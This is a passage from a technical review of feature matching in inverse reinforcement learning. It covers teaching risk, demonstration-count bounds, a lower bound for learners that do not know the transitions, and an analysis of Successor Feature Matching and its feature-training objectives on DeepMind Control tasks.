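For a learner that already sees cells 3 and 5, adding cell 1 lowers the teaching risk from 0.77 to 0.45 but gives it no new information. The agent is in cell 1, 3 or 5 at every even step, so the discounted visits to these three cells always total 5.26, and the learner could already work out the visits to cell 1 from the other two. For a similar reason, a learner that sees cells 1, 4 and 5 has a positive risk but can't lose any reward. Teaching risk depends only on the features and the reward weights, so it doesn't account for what the learner can infer from the rules of the world.

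It also does not depend on the expert. The gap of 4.74 arises when the expert moves between cells 3 and 4 and the learner moves between cells 3 and 2. The original expert, who moves between cells 4 and 5, is safe with any learner that sees cell 5.

### Approximate matches

A learner rarely matches the totals exactly. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers this case. If the learner's view of the two feature expectations differs by less than ε, then

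|J(π_E) − J(π)| < ε/σ + ρ · diameter

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector perpendicular to its kernel. The proof splits the difference in feature expectations into a visible part and a hidden part, as with w\*. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ and w\* has length 1, so this part adds less than ε/σ to the gap. The hidden part has length at most the diameter, and its inner product with w\* depends only on the hidden part of w\*, which gives the second term.

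When A only selects cells, σ = 1. σ becomes small when some information has only a small weight in the learner's features. In the earlier example, the reward was −|x| and the features were x and x + 0.01·|x|. If the full list of features is x and |x|, the teaching risk is zero, but σ is about 0.007, so the bound multiplies any mismatch by 141, the length of the weight vector. A feature map can therefore have zero teaching risk and still give a guarantee too loose to be useful.

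Haug and colleagues tested how well the risk predicts performance in 20-by-20 grids. Each grid had 100 square blocks, with one true feature per block and random reward weights. Each learner had a random matrix A with between 1 and 100 rows (five matrices for each number of rows) and used Abbeel and Ng's procedure to match an optimal expert. Performance varied less between learners as the risk fell. But learners with a fairly high risk often did well too, and Haug and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 is too conservative in general.

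High risk did less harm when γ was closer to 1. The paper's explanation is that with little discounting, a long walk reduces the learner's return only slightly, so it is enough to know where some rewarding block is. The results may also have been good because the experts were all optimal. In the corridor, the optimal expert's totals are the hardest to reach by other means, so learners imitating a mediocre expert might have had more ways to go wrong.

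Random features reduce the risk slowly. If the rows of A point in random directions, the squared risk in these grids averages 1 − ℓ/100 with ℓ features. Fifty features leave a risk of about 0.71, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 99. A single feature that points along w\* would reduce it to zero. Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features to the learner's view. In each round, the teacher chooses the available feature that lowers the risk most.

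### Does the expert look optimal to the learner?

If the expert is known to be optimal, it might be possible to detect that the learner's features are inadequate. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 seems to support this. They state that if the risk is positive, the truly optimal policy is not optimal under any reward the learner's features can express.

The corridor contradicts this conclusion. A learner that sees cells 3 and 5 has a risk of 0.77, yet a reward of 1 on cell 5 makes the expert's policy optimal. Even for the learner that sees only the middle cell, a reward of −1 there makes both the expert's policy and its mirror image optimal.

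An assumption behind the proof explains the apparent contradiction. The feature expectations of all policies form a solid body, and Haug and colleagues assume that its surface is smooth, like a ball's. The best policy for the weights w corresponds to the point of the body furthest in the direction of w. On a ball, each surface point is furthest in exactly one direction, so an optimal policy for w\* is optimal for no other direction. A learner that can't express w\* then can't express any reward that makes the expert optimal. If the body is a cube instead, a corner is furthest in many directions, and the learner may be able to express one of them.

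In problems with finitely many states and actions, the body has flat faces and corners, like the cube, because occupancy measures must satisfy linear flow equations and have no negative entries. Proposition 1 therefore does not apply.

Theorem 2 of the same paper gives a more useful relation in the other direction. There is always some weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

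diameter · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction. The weight vector comes from the visible part of w\*, translated into the learner's features. When ρ is small, the bound is small, so an optimal expert looks nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express. As ρ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit and gives no information. For cells 1, 3 and 5 it allows a shortfall of 4.51, although the visible part of the reward, −1 on cell 1 and 1 on cell 5, makes the expert exactly optimal.

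By the contrapositive of Theorem 2, if an expert known to be optimal looks far from optimal under every reward the learner can express, the teaching risk must be substantial. The risk can also be substantial without this warning sign, as the learner in the middle cell shows.

### What a longer list costs

Giving each state its own feature removes the teaching risk for every reward that depends only on the state, but the learner then has to match the expert's whole occupancy measure and estimate how often the expert visits each state.

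One can calculate how many demonstrations are enough for this. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total along a path lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The learner averages this total over m independent demonstrations. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expectation, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

2·exp(−2m·t²·(1−γ)²)

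With d features, the probability that any of the averages is off by more than t is at most d times as large. To keep the Euclidean error (the length of the vector of errors) below η, it is enough that no single error exceeds η/√d. Setting the total probability of failure to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ d / (2η²(1−γ)²) · ln(2d/δ)

For γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a Euclidean error of 1, this is about 1,300 demonstrations for 5 features (250 × 5.30) and about 55,000 for 128 features (6,400 × 8.54). Abbeel and Ng's formula requires four times as many because they reserve half of the tolerance for the search for a matching policy. This is why the earlier figure for 15 features was about 19,000, while the figure here is about 4,800.

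Syed and Schapire make the dependence on d, the number of features, only logarithmic by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. The error in the return is then a weighted average of the errors in the individual totals, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and each error doesn't have to be shrunk by √d.

| Features | Demonstrations for a Euclidean error of 1 | Demonstrations for an error of 1 in each total |
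|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,300 | 265 |
| 15 | 4,800 | 320 |
| 128 | 55,000 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 530 |

Syed and Schapire's complete formula for the number of demonstrations is 2/(ε′(1−γ))²·ln(2d/δ), where ε′ is at most a third of the tolerance for the final return. For a tolerance of 1 and 128 features, it gives about 15,000 demonstrations, while Abbeel and Ng's gives about 219,000. Below nine features, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives the smaller number. Syed and Schapire believe, citing a conversation with Abbeel, that the improved analysis also applies to the older algorithm, and they do not claim that their own algorithm needs fewer demonstrations.

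Their algorithm has a different advantage, in that the learner can outdo a poor expert. It assumes that the designer has given every feature the right sign, so that more of it is never worse. The corridor expert who blunders at the start earns 4.92. If the designer marks cell 2 as bad and cells 4 and 5 as good, the learner can improve on this by going straight to the right, which gives fewer visits to cell 2 and more to cells 4 and 5. That path is better whatever the sizes of the weights, and it earns 6.63.

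The logarithm looks like a licence to add as many features as one likes, but the limit on the weights matters more as the list grows. With one feature per state, the weights are the rewards themselves. In a world of 128 cells with a reward of 1 or −1 in each, their absolute values sum to 128, and small errors in many totals can add up to a large error in the return. One can bound this sum directly, using the fact that the visits to all states together always total 1/(1−γ). For S states, the sum of the absolute errors is on average at most

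√(S/m) / (1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, an average error of 1 or less therefore takes 100 demonstrations per state, or 12,800 for 128 cells and 100 million for a million states. The logarithmic bound is useful when a few features in a long list account for most of the reward, but matching a whole occupancy measure still takes many demonstrations when the reward is spread over all states.

All these numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but fewer may be enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for totals that jump between 0 and 10 from one demonstration to the next. The corridor's expert always takes the same path, so a single demonstration gives all its totals exactly, however many features there are. For Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations as sufficient to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95%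 confidence, but a few were enough to come close to the expert. Imitation from one demonstration is likewise possible when the expert's totals vary little.

Still, the bounds let us compare the two errors. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations, γ = 0.9 and the weight vector has length 1. Going from 5 to 128 features raises the bound on the estimation error from 1.15 to 7.39. The remainder adds at most 20·max|e|, so the longer list improves the guarantee only if it lowers max|e| by more than 0.31. With 100,000 demonstrations, the threshold falls to 0.03. A designer with few demonstrations may therefore get a better guarantee from a short list that expresses the reward imperfectly.

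### When the learner knows the reward but not the world

So far the learner has been able to work out what its own policies will do. Abbeel and Ng assume a program that finds the best policy for any given reward, and in their grid experiment that program had the exact transition probabilities. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) proves a lower bound for learners that don't know the transitions. Even with the true reward, such a learner may need a number of attempts that grows with the number of states.

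Their theorem concerns reward realizability, which means that the learner's class of candidate rewards includes the true one. Ideally, a guarantee would be representation-dependent, so that the amount of data needed depends on the size of this class rather than on the number of states. In their construction, the class is as small as possible because it contains only the true reward.

Every episode has two steps. The agent begins in one of X + 1 start states and chooses between two actions. One action leads to a good end state, with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad end state, with reward 0. Each start state has its own pair of end states. The reward function is the same in every version of the problem, but the action that leads to the good end state can differ. For X of the start states, a hidden bit determines which action that is. The expert knows the bits and always earns 1.

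Each of these X start states is rare, occurring with probability q = 4ε/X, where ε is the acceptable loss. The remaining start state, which has no hidden bit, occurs the rest of the time. In each round, the learner tries a policy, observes the states it visits, and may ask the expert what to do in them, but it does not observe rewards. A single visit to a rare start state reveals its bit, either through the expert's answer or through the end state that follows.

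The probability that a given rare state has not come up in n rounds is (1 − q)ⁿ. The learner then has no information about its bit, so whatever it does there will be wrong half the time on average. Adding up over the X rare states, the average loss is at least

X · q · ½ · (1 − q)ⁿ = 2ε · (1 − q)ⁿ

If n is less than X/(8ε), then (1 − q)ⁿ is at least 1 − nq, which is more than one half, and the loss is more than ε. This loss is an average over all combinations of bits, so for any algorithm, at least one combination gives a loss of more than ε. With X = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, each rare state comes up on average once in 5,000 rounds, and every algorithm needs at least 2,500 rounds to guarantee a loss of at most ε. With a million rare states, it needs at least 2.5 million.

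If the reward itself is the only feature, the span condition holds exactly, with a weight of 1. One demonstration is enough to learn the expert's total, which is always 1, but the learner still can't match it because it doesn't know which action leads where. The successor feature of a start state and an action is 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong, so learning the successor features means learning the hidden bits one by one.

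This makes problems with two steps very different from problems with one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi et al., 2025) shows that when each episode consists of a single decision, such as answering a question, a small class of rewards is enough for the learner to match the expert's reward. A question may have many correct answers, and the learner needs to give only one, so it doesn't have to copy the expert's choice among them. If the class contained only the true reward, the learner would need no demonstrations. The reward in a one-step problem applies to the action itself, whereas in the two-step construction it applies to the state the action leads to.

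The lower bound is consistent with the guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, because a learner that knows the transitions knows all the bits from the start. Viano and colleagues list Syed and Schapire's result, which depends logarithmically on the number of features, as one that requires known transitions. They also note that their bound does not apply when a language model writes text, since adding a word to a text has a predictable result. The bound requires either many questions to the expert or many trials by the learner, so a learner with few demonstrations can make up for the shortage by exploring alone.

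Viano and colleagues propose to represent the expert's action values instead of the reward. The number of queries their algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the size of the learner's function class, provided that the class contains these values and the learner can query the expert in states it reaches itself. Action values contain the missing information, since they are higher for the action that leads to the good end state. But a class that covers every version of the problem must contain a separate function for each combination of bits, or 2ˣ functions for x rare states. The logarithm of this number is again proportional to x.

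## The argument for learning the features instead of supplying them

The bounds so far assume a given list of features and offer little help in finding a good one. A designer who knows the task can supply the list, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving, or the learner can train its own features while it practises. The argument for learning the features rests on a conjecture about what they can express and on one set of experiments.

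### What a designer can supply

*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged features for several simulated robots. The paper studies zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which a program trains without rewards so that it can later produce a policy for a new reward without further training. The program learns its own features, but as functions of a few hand-picked quantities instead of the robot's full state.

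| Robot | Numbers in the full state | Quantities picked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (two legs) | 17 | forward velocity, angular momentum |
| Walker (two legs) | 24 | forward velocity, torso height, uprightness |
| Hopper (one leg) | 15 | forward velocity, height of the torso above the foot |
| Quadruped (four legs) | 78 | torso velocity, uprightness |
| Point in a maze | 4 | the two position coordinates |

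They explain that predicting the future of every part of a complicated state is very difficult and generally takes many features, whereas the rewards people care about often depend on only a small part of the state. Their test tasks have rewards of this kind. The rewards for walking and running rise in proportion to the robot's velocity, up to a target. The walker's reward for standing depends on its torso being upright and at a minimum height.

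Using privileged features this way requires less of the designer than the span condition does, because the reward may be any function of the hand-picked quantities. If feature matching used the same quantities directly as features, it could fail even with the reward for running. Suppose the target speed is 2 metres per second and the expert always runs at that speed, earning a reward of 1 at every step. A learner that spends half its discounted time at 4 metres per second and half standing still has the same total velocity but earns only half the reward. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply the capped velocity as a feature, which requires knowing the target speed.

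Even the weaker requirement is easy to fail. The walker and the hopper also have to do flips, and the reward for a flip includes angular momentum, which is not on either robot's list. The quadruped's reward for jumping includes the height of its centre of mass, which is also missing from its list. The designers left these features out even though they knew all the test tasks in advance. They don't compare their lists with the full state, so the paper doesn't show how much the lists help or how much the omissions hurt.

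Bagot, Mets and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in using successor features to transfer what an agent has learned from one task to another. Training is much more stable with a well-chosen set of basic rewards as the features than with learned features, but the agent can't generalise to rewards outside that set.

### Successor Feature Matching

Jain and colleagues call their method Successor Feature Matching. The learner gets the states from an expert's demonstration, without actions or rewards, and can practise in the environment. It trains a policy network to choose actions, a network for the successor features ψ, and a network for the feature map φ, which has 128 features.

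Many imitation methods set up a game between two networks. An adversary searches for the reward under which the expert outperforms the learner by the most, and the learner then trains on that reward. This game can be unstable, and each round involves a costly reinforcement learning problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, however, the adversary's problem has an exact solution, which is the witness. With weights of length at most B, it is

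w = B · (μ(π_E) − μ(π)) / ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖

No second network is needed to find it. Abbeel and Ng's procedure computes the best policy for its weights before looking for new ones, whereas Jain and colleagues change the policy only slightly before updating the weights. They do this by gradient descent on half the squared distance between the two feature expectations,

½ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖²

A small step reduces this quantity exactly when it raises the learner's return under the reward with weights μ(π_E) − μ(π), which is the witness up to a scale factor.

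In the corridor with one feature per cell, suppose the learner steps right from cell 3 with probability p and left otherwise, then shuttles between the two outer cells on that side. The distance between its feature expectations and the expert's is 9.01·(1 − p), so half the squared distance is 40.6·(1 − p)². Gradient descent raises p in ever smaller steps until the learner always goes right.

A practical difficulty is that feature expectations are totals from the start, so the formula for the gap only mentions the policy's actions in starting states. To train the policy in other states too, Jain and colleagues rewrite the learner's feature expectations as an average over stored steps from s to s′:

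μ(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[f(s) − γ·f(s′)], where f(s) = ψ(s, π(s))

This result, the paper's Proposition 1, follows from the cancellation behind potential shaping. Along any path, the discounted sum of f(s) − γ·f(s′) equals f at the starting state, whichever policy produced the path. The learner can therefore reuse steps from earlier policies, which it keeps in a replay buffer.

For example, let x/2 be the only feature in the corridor, and let the current policy go right. Then f has the earlier values, (3.92, 5.47, 6.63, 7.37, 7.63). Suppose the stored path comes from an early policy that went left and visited cells 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. The difference f(s) − 0.9·f(s′) is 1.71 for the first step and then alternates between 1.94 and −1. The discounted sum of these differences is 6.63, the correct total for going right from cell 3, even though the stored path never enters cells 4 or 5.

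The calculation depends on giving later steps less weight, so the proof draws steps from discounted occupancy measures. A replay buffer usually returns every stored step with equal probability, and no correction for this appears in the published algorithm. With equal weights, a long path in the example would give about 4.7, the average of f over cells 1 and 2, instead of the value of f at the start. If the program samples this way, it doesn't match the feature expectations, however good its features are.

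To improve the policy, the program takes a batch of stored states and calculates how each of the 128 successor features would change if the action changed slightly. It multiplies each change by the current gap in that feature and adds up the results to find the direction to adjust the policy. This works for robots because their actions are continuous. Repeated adjustments lead to a local minimum of the squared distance, where Jain and colleagues expect the distance to be small.

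The learner does not need the expert's actions, because φ depends only on the state. Jain and colleagues suggest that it could therefore learn from video or motion capture. But state-only features can't express rewards that depend on the action, such as a penalty for effort. One could train features on state-action pairs, but computing the expert's totals would then require the expert's actions.

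*Revisiting Successor Features for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the method, had an extra term in its training objective, so that the learner matched the expert's discounted totals from every state in the demonstration as well as from the start. This can make up for a missing feature. In the corridor with the reward −|x| and the single feature x, a learner in the outer cells matched the coin-tossing expert's total of 0 from the start. From cell 2, the expert's average total is −1, because it returns to the centre, while the learner's is −14.74. The extra term would penalise this learner heavily, even though x can't express the reward. The later algorithm matches only the totals from the start, so it relies more on the features.

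### Would rich features contain the reward?

The workshop version describes learning the features as "lifting one of the primary limitations of feature matching". The later paper bases this claim on the conjecture that features trained to tell behaviours apart are rich enough for their span to contain the expert's reward. To get such features, Jain and colleagues use unsupervised skill discovery, a family of methods that train an agent without rewards to behave in many different ways.

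One generally can't ensure the span condition without privileged information, and a simple calculation shows how far short a small set of features may fall. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the vector of their rewards points in a random direction. Its projection onto the span of any 128 independent features has, on average, 12.8% of its squared length. This average is the same for every such set of features, so no training method can improve on it for random rewards. Learned features can do better than random ones only if experts' rewards have some structure that the training picks up. Such structure seems likely, since people don't design a robot's reward by assigning a random number to each state. The conjecture that learned features span the expert's reward is therefore as much about which rewards people use as about how the features are trained.

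Whether distinguishing behaviours makes features rich depends on which behaviours. A single feature can distinguish any finite collection of policies that differ in their discounted state visits. If we assign a random number to every state, the policies will almost certainly have different discounted totals. But a learner can also use policies outside this collection. If one policy has a higher total than the expert and another has a lower one, the learner can match the expert's total by choosing between them at random with suitable probabilities, whatever return this earns.

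If features distinguish every pair of policies, including random mixtures, then matching the expert's features guarantees matching its return under any reward. But distinguishing every pair took 300 features with only 100 states and 4 actions. For robots with continuous states and actions, 128 features can't distinguish all policies, so the conjecture has to be that they distinguish policies whose returns differ under the expert's reward.

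Distinguishing states doesn't guarantee the right span either. Jain and colleagues refer to skill-discovery features whose distances approximate the number of steps between states. In the corridor, the position x does this exactly. For example, cells 1 and 4 are three steps apart, and their positions differ by 3. An agent could use x to learn to reach any cell, but no multiple of x equals −|x|.

The main experiment trains the features differently. A second network takes φ(s) and the action and predicts the next state s′, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error. Jain and colleagues chose this objective because it gave better results overall than the other features they tried, including the skill-discovery features that motivated the conjecture. The objective encourages φ to keep the information that predicts the next state. But the second network is nonlinear, so it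 can use information that no weighted sum of the features expresses. For instance, if φ contained the robot's velocity, the second network could predict well even if the capped velocity were outside the span.

Training the features alongside the policy also moves the target, because the expert's feature expectations depend on φ even though the demonstration stays the same. Suppose training gradually turns the feature x into −x. The span doesn't change, but the original corridor expert's total goes from 13.26 to −13.26. To keep the target from changing abruptly, Jain and colleagues use an exponential moving average of the expert's totals, which gives older values less weight. If 13.26 and −13.26 had equal weight, the target would be 0, which is the total of a policy that goes left half the time. The successor features also lag behind when φ changes. In practice φ changes only a little at each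 step, so the lag may be small.

Changing φ during training may also help, because a policy that matches the expert on one version of the features while earning less reward may not match on the next. But the objective uses only the latest features, so the learner can return to a policy that an earlier version would have ruled out. Training the features in advance avoids the moving target, and Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues do this for imitation from a few demonstrations.

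The feature map φ trains on the learner's own experience, but the program applies it to the expert's states from the beginning. An untrained walker mostly falls over, so at first φ has to assign features to a running gait without having trained on one. As the learner improves, its experience should become more like the expert's, which helps concentrate the features on relevant states. The demonstration influences the features only through this change in the learner's experience, because the objective for φ doesn't refer to the expert.

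None of these objections proves that learned features fail in practice. Jain and colleagues cite experiments, not a proof, as evidence that such features can work: "Our experimental results validate that indeed this can be achieved." The theoretical question was still open a few months after they first posted the paper, when *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) described it as unclear what makes a good set of base features for a wide range of tasks beyond their span.

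### Ten tasks with one demonstration

The experiment covers ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard collection of simulated robots that includes the cheetah, the walker and the quadruped above. For each task, Jain and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward for a million steps with TD3, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then recorded one demonstration and used it to train each imitation method for a million steps, repeating each run with 10 random seeds. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the reward is at most 1 per step, so no return can exceed 1,000.

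Two of the competitors, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, also had access to the expert's actions. IQ-Learn infers action values from the demonstration without an adversary. Moment matching, GAIfO and OPOLO learned from states alone, as Successor Feature Matching does, but they are adversarial. Moment matching trains a network to tell the learner from the expert using single states, and GAIfO does the same using pairs of successive states. Jain and colleagues adapted moment matching to work without actions, and they wrote their own version of GAIfO because they knew of no official one. They gave both methods TD7, the newer algorithm on which they also based their own method.

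They report a mean normalised return 16% higher than the competitors', on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table gives the average returns before normalisation for the methods that use only states.

| Task | Successor Feature Matching | Moment matching | GAIfO | OPOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 649 | 782 | 777 | 748 |
| Cheetah Walk | 945 | 896 | 885 | 919 |
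| Quadruped Jump | 799 | 489 | 506 | 199 |
| Quadruped Run | 672 | 434 | 289 | 292 |
| Quadruped Stand | 942 | 752 | 805 | 379 |
| Quadruped Walk | 760 | 845 | 656 | 392 |
| Walker Flip | 857 | 249 | 544 | 914 |
| Walker Run | 654 | 497 | 691 | 706 |
| Walker Stand | 909 | 574 | 810 | 846 |
| Walker Walk | 917 | 725 | 793 | 739 |
| Average | 810 | 624 | 676 | 613 |

Successor Feature Matching has the highest return on six of the ten tasks. Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn average only 139 and 122.

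Much of the advantage comes from the quadruped. On its four tasks, Successor Feature Matching averages 793 and moment matching, the next best, averages 630. On the other six tasks, Successor Feature Matching averages 822 and OPOLO averages 812. Variation across seeds doesn't explain the loss to moment matching on Cheetah Run, where the gap is 133 and the standard deviation is below 40 for both methods. The difference on Quadruped Walk is less certain, because returns vary by well over 100 from seed to seed.

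Successor Feature Matching was also often more consistent. On Quadruped Stand, its standard deviation was 26, compared with 272 for moment matching and 212 for GAIfO. It depends less on the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, too. When Jain and colleagues replaced TD7 with the older TD3, its average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and moment matching's from 624 to 420. A version with a policy that samples its actions, instead of always taking the same action in a given state, averaged 775.

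These are good results for a method that needs neither the expert's actions nor an adversary. They also improve on the workshop version, which used different simulated tasks and claimed only to match adversarial methods.

### What the returns reveal about the features

The paper reports returns but never measures how well the features fit the true reward. A learner can earn a high return with features that miss part of the reward. In the corridor, a single feature for cell 5 was enough to imitate the optimal expert, because only the expert's own behaviour could reach its total for that feature. The experts in this experiment trained at length on the true reward, so their feature totals may also be hard to match without behaving as they do.

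A low return doesn't show that the features are the problem either. Switching from TD7 to TD3 lowered the return on Cheetah Run from 649 to 515 and raised it on Quadruped Walk from 760 to 829, although the training objective for the features was the same. If the choice of algorithm can change returns this much in either direction, we can't tell whether the method does worse than moment matching on Cheetah Run because of missing features, the policy's training or the moving target.

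The paper also doesn't report how far the learner's feature expectations remained from the expert's. The program uses a version of this distance to select which policy to keep, so the figures would have been available. Without them, we don't know whether the learners matched the features. A learner that came close to the expert's return without matching the features would be evidence for the method but not for the argument behind it.

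Even an exact match would not guarantee the scores in the table. The method matches totals discounted at γ = 0.99, and the guarantee applies to the return with the same discount, which puts 95% of the weight on the first 300 steps. The scores count all 1,000 steps equally. A robot that ran like the expert for 300 steps and then fell over could have almost the same discounted totals but less than a third of the expert's score. The high scores suggest that this rarely happened, but the two-line proof can't explain why.

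The experiment does provide some evidence that the features didn't miss most of the reward. If they had, the learners could have matched them and still behaved badly, and this would probably have shown up in at least some of the ten tasks. But the rewards in these tasks mostly depend on a few physical quantities, such as velocity and torso height, which also matter for predicting a robot's next state. Features trained on such predictions may fit these rewards well and still do badly on a reward that depends on something with little effect on the robot's motion, such as the colour of the ground it walks on.

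Testing whether learned features can replace privileged ones requires running the same method with both. Jain and colleagues compare several kinds of features, but none were designed by someone who knows the reward. For the walker, they could easily have supplied capped velocity, torso height and uprightness, and the difference in return would have shown what the learner loses by training its own features. The simulator also provides the true reward at every step, so they could have regressed it on the 128 features over the states that the expert and the learner visit.

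## What different training objectives put into the features

Jain and colleagues ran their method with six kinds of features, and its average return over the ten tasks ranged from 534 to 810. They changed only how they trained φ, keeping the matching algorithm and the demonstrations the same. A training objective affects the span because it lets φ drop some differences between states, without determining the form in which φ stores the rest.

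### Random networks and autoencoders

The simplest option is a network with random weights that is never trained. Each feature is an arbitrary nonlinear mixture of everything in the state. In the corridor, five such features would almost certainly express every reward, because there are only five cells. For the quadruped, the reward has to be a combination of 128 mixtures of 78 numbers. A reward with a sharp threshold in one of those numbers, such as a minimum torso height, is probably hard to express this way. Random features do have the advantage of staying fixed, so the expert's totals stay fixed too.

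An autoencoder trains φ together with a second network f, which has to reconstruct the state from the features. The loss, averaged over states in the replay buffer, is

E‖f(φ(s)) − s‖²

This forces φ to give different features to states that differ noticeably. If there were fewer features than numbers in the state, φ would mainly encode the numbers that vary most, but 128 features are enough to encode all 78. But φ can arrange the information in any way that f can undo. In the corridor, using the position x as the only feature brings the loss to zero, yet the reward −|x| is still outside the span.

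Even a small change to the network can move rewards in and out of the span without affecting the loss. The feature network that Jain and colleagues describe ends by rescaling its 128 outputs so that φ(s) has length 1 in every state. Suppose that the outputs in the corridor are 1 and x before this step. The rescaled features are

1/√(1+x²) = (0.45, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0.45)

x/√(1+x²) = (−0.89, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0.89)

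A regression on the scaled features explains only 96% of the original reward x/2, which the unscaled features expressed exactly. But the first feature now peaks in the middle, so matching it guarantees the expert's return under −|x|, for the same reason that matching x² did. The autoencoder's loss is zero with or without the scaling, because f can recover x by dividing the second feature by the first.

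### Predicting actions and predicting states

An inverse dynamics model takes the features of two successive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other:

E‖f(φ(s), φ(s′)) − a‖²

Here φ must keep whatever reveals the action and may drop everything else. In the corridor, the remainder of the cell number after division by 3 is enough. The remainders of cells 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2, and a step to the right always moves the remainder one place forward in the cycle 0, 1, 2. So φ can give cells 1 and 4 the same features, and likewise cells 2 and 5. The reward is −1 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 4, so no function of these features, linear or nonlinear, can equal it.

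This can make imitation fail. Suppose the expert shuttles between cells 4 and 5 in ten runs out of eleven, and between cells 3 and 2 in the other one. Its average return is 5.81. The mirror-image policy spends the same discounted time as the expert in cells 1 and 4 together (4.31), in cells 2 and 5 together (4.31) and in cell 3 (1.39). It therefore matches the expert in every feature, but its average return is −5.81.

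A robot's leg joint movements may reveal the action well enough for φ to leave out how upright the torso is or how fast it is moving. Rewards for standing or running would then be hard to express.

In forward dynamics, the objective of the main experiment, f predicts the next state:

E‖f(φ(s), a) − s′‖²

(The paper's listing of this network shows f outputting an action, which contradicts the formula and is presumably an error.) A robot's state changes only slightly in one time step, so predicting the next state is almost the same task as reconstructing the current one. φ can drop only information that has no effect on the next state or that can be inferred from the action.

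The corridor has an example of the latter. The agent can only move inward from either end, so if f is given that the agent is at an end and steps right, that is enough to determine that it was in cell 1. φ can therefore give cells 1 and 5 the same features, although their rewards are −1 and 1. An expert that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 in half of its runs and between cells 3 and 2 in the rest earns 2.13. Its mirror image matches all its feature totals but earns −2.13. Robots can usually try any action in any state, so forward features should lose less information in robotics. The problem of form remains, as with the autoencoder.

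### Distance as travel time

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, train φ so that the distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ approximates the number of steps an optimal agent needs from state s to a goal g. For a recorded step from s to s′ and a randomly drawn goal g, the error is

δ = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ − (1 + γ·‖φ̄(s′) − φ̄(g)‖)

where φ̄ is an older copy of φ. (If s is already the goal, the 1 drops out.) The loss is the average of δ², with more weight on positive errors than on negative ones. A positive error means that the step has revealed a shorter route than the features indicated. A negative error may only mean that the agent stepped away from the goal. The uneven weighting therefore moves the distances towards the shortest travel times.

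The features preserve how many steps apart states are and may drop anything that doesn't affect travel time. Park and colleagues name three limitations. First, the distance between two states' features is the same in both directions, while travel times may differ. Second, there may be no way to arrange the states so that these distances match travel times exactly. Third, the loss includes a discount factor, although a count of steps is not discounted.

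The symmetry could matter for walking robots, which fall over quickly but take longer to get up. The features can represent only one distance between standing and lying, and the uneven weighting favours the shorter one. If the two states end up close together, a reward for staying upright needs large weights. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) takes up this problem and reports that no earlier method combined direction-dependent distances with the triangle inequality and unsupervised training.

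The discount factor, however, may help the features span the reward. With γ = 0.9, the discounted travel time is 1 for one step and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for two. The distance from cell 1 to cell 3 is then less than the sum of the two steps, so cells 1, 2 and 3 can't lie on a straight line. Four or more features can reproduce all the discounted distances in the corridor exactly, and the five cells then lie on a curve that bends in four dimensions. Every reward, including −|x|, is a weighted sum of such features plus a constant. The curve becomes straighter as γ approaches 1, so the weights have to grow.

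The method of Park and colleagues shows how an agent can use x to reach every cell even though x can't express −|x|. They train a policy to move in any given direction z, using the reward z·(φ(s′) − φ(s)). Along a path, the discounted sum of these rewards is (1−γ)/γ times the discounted sum of z·φ(s), minus a constant. For a fixed z, the best policy is therefore also the best one for the reward z·φ(s), which lies in the span. To reach a goal, however, they recompute z at every step so that it points from the current state towards the goal. With x as the only feature, an agent sent to the middle of the corridor would go right from the left half and left from the right half.

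The guarantee for feature matching concerns one weight vector for the whole path, so the weights can't change partway. This weakens the conjecture that learned features contain the expert's reward. Jain and colleagues cite Hilbert representations as an example for that conjecture.

### Features that separate the learner from the expert

The adversarial objective is the only one of the six that refers to the expert. It trains φ to make the average features of the learner's states differ as much as possible from those of the expert's states:

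−‖E_learner[φ(s)] − E_expert[φ(s)]‖²

φ has to keep whatever currently tells the two apart, and it may drop everything on which they agree. If a walker moves at the right speed but stoops, the features will concentrate on posture, and a reward for speed may no longer be in the span. Should the learner then slow down, further training can bring speed back into the features.

When the feature vector φ(s) has length 1, this objective's loss is lowest if φ(s) equals a fixed vector u in every state that the expert visits more often than the learner, and −u in every state that the learner visits more often. All 128 features then encode only which of the two visits the state more often. No other objective on the list has an optimum with such a small span.

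Jain and colleagues include adversarial features only for comparison, because their method is meant to work without an adversary. Training these features required some of the stabilising measures that adversarial imitation methods need, including a penalty on steep gradients and a decaying learning rate.

### The results of the comparison

Each kind of feature had 128 entries. The random features stayed fixed, and the others were trained alongside the policy. The table gives mean returns over 10 seeds, averaged over each robot's tasks.

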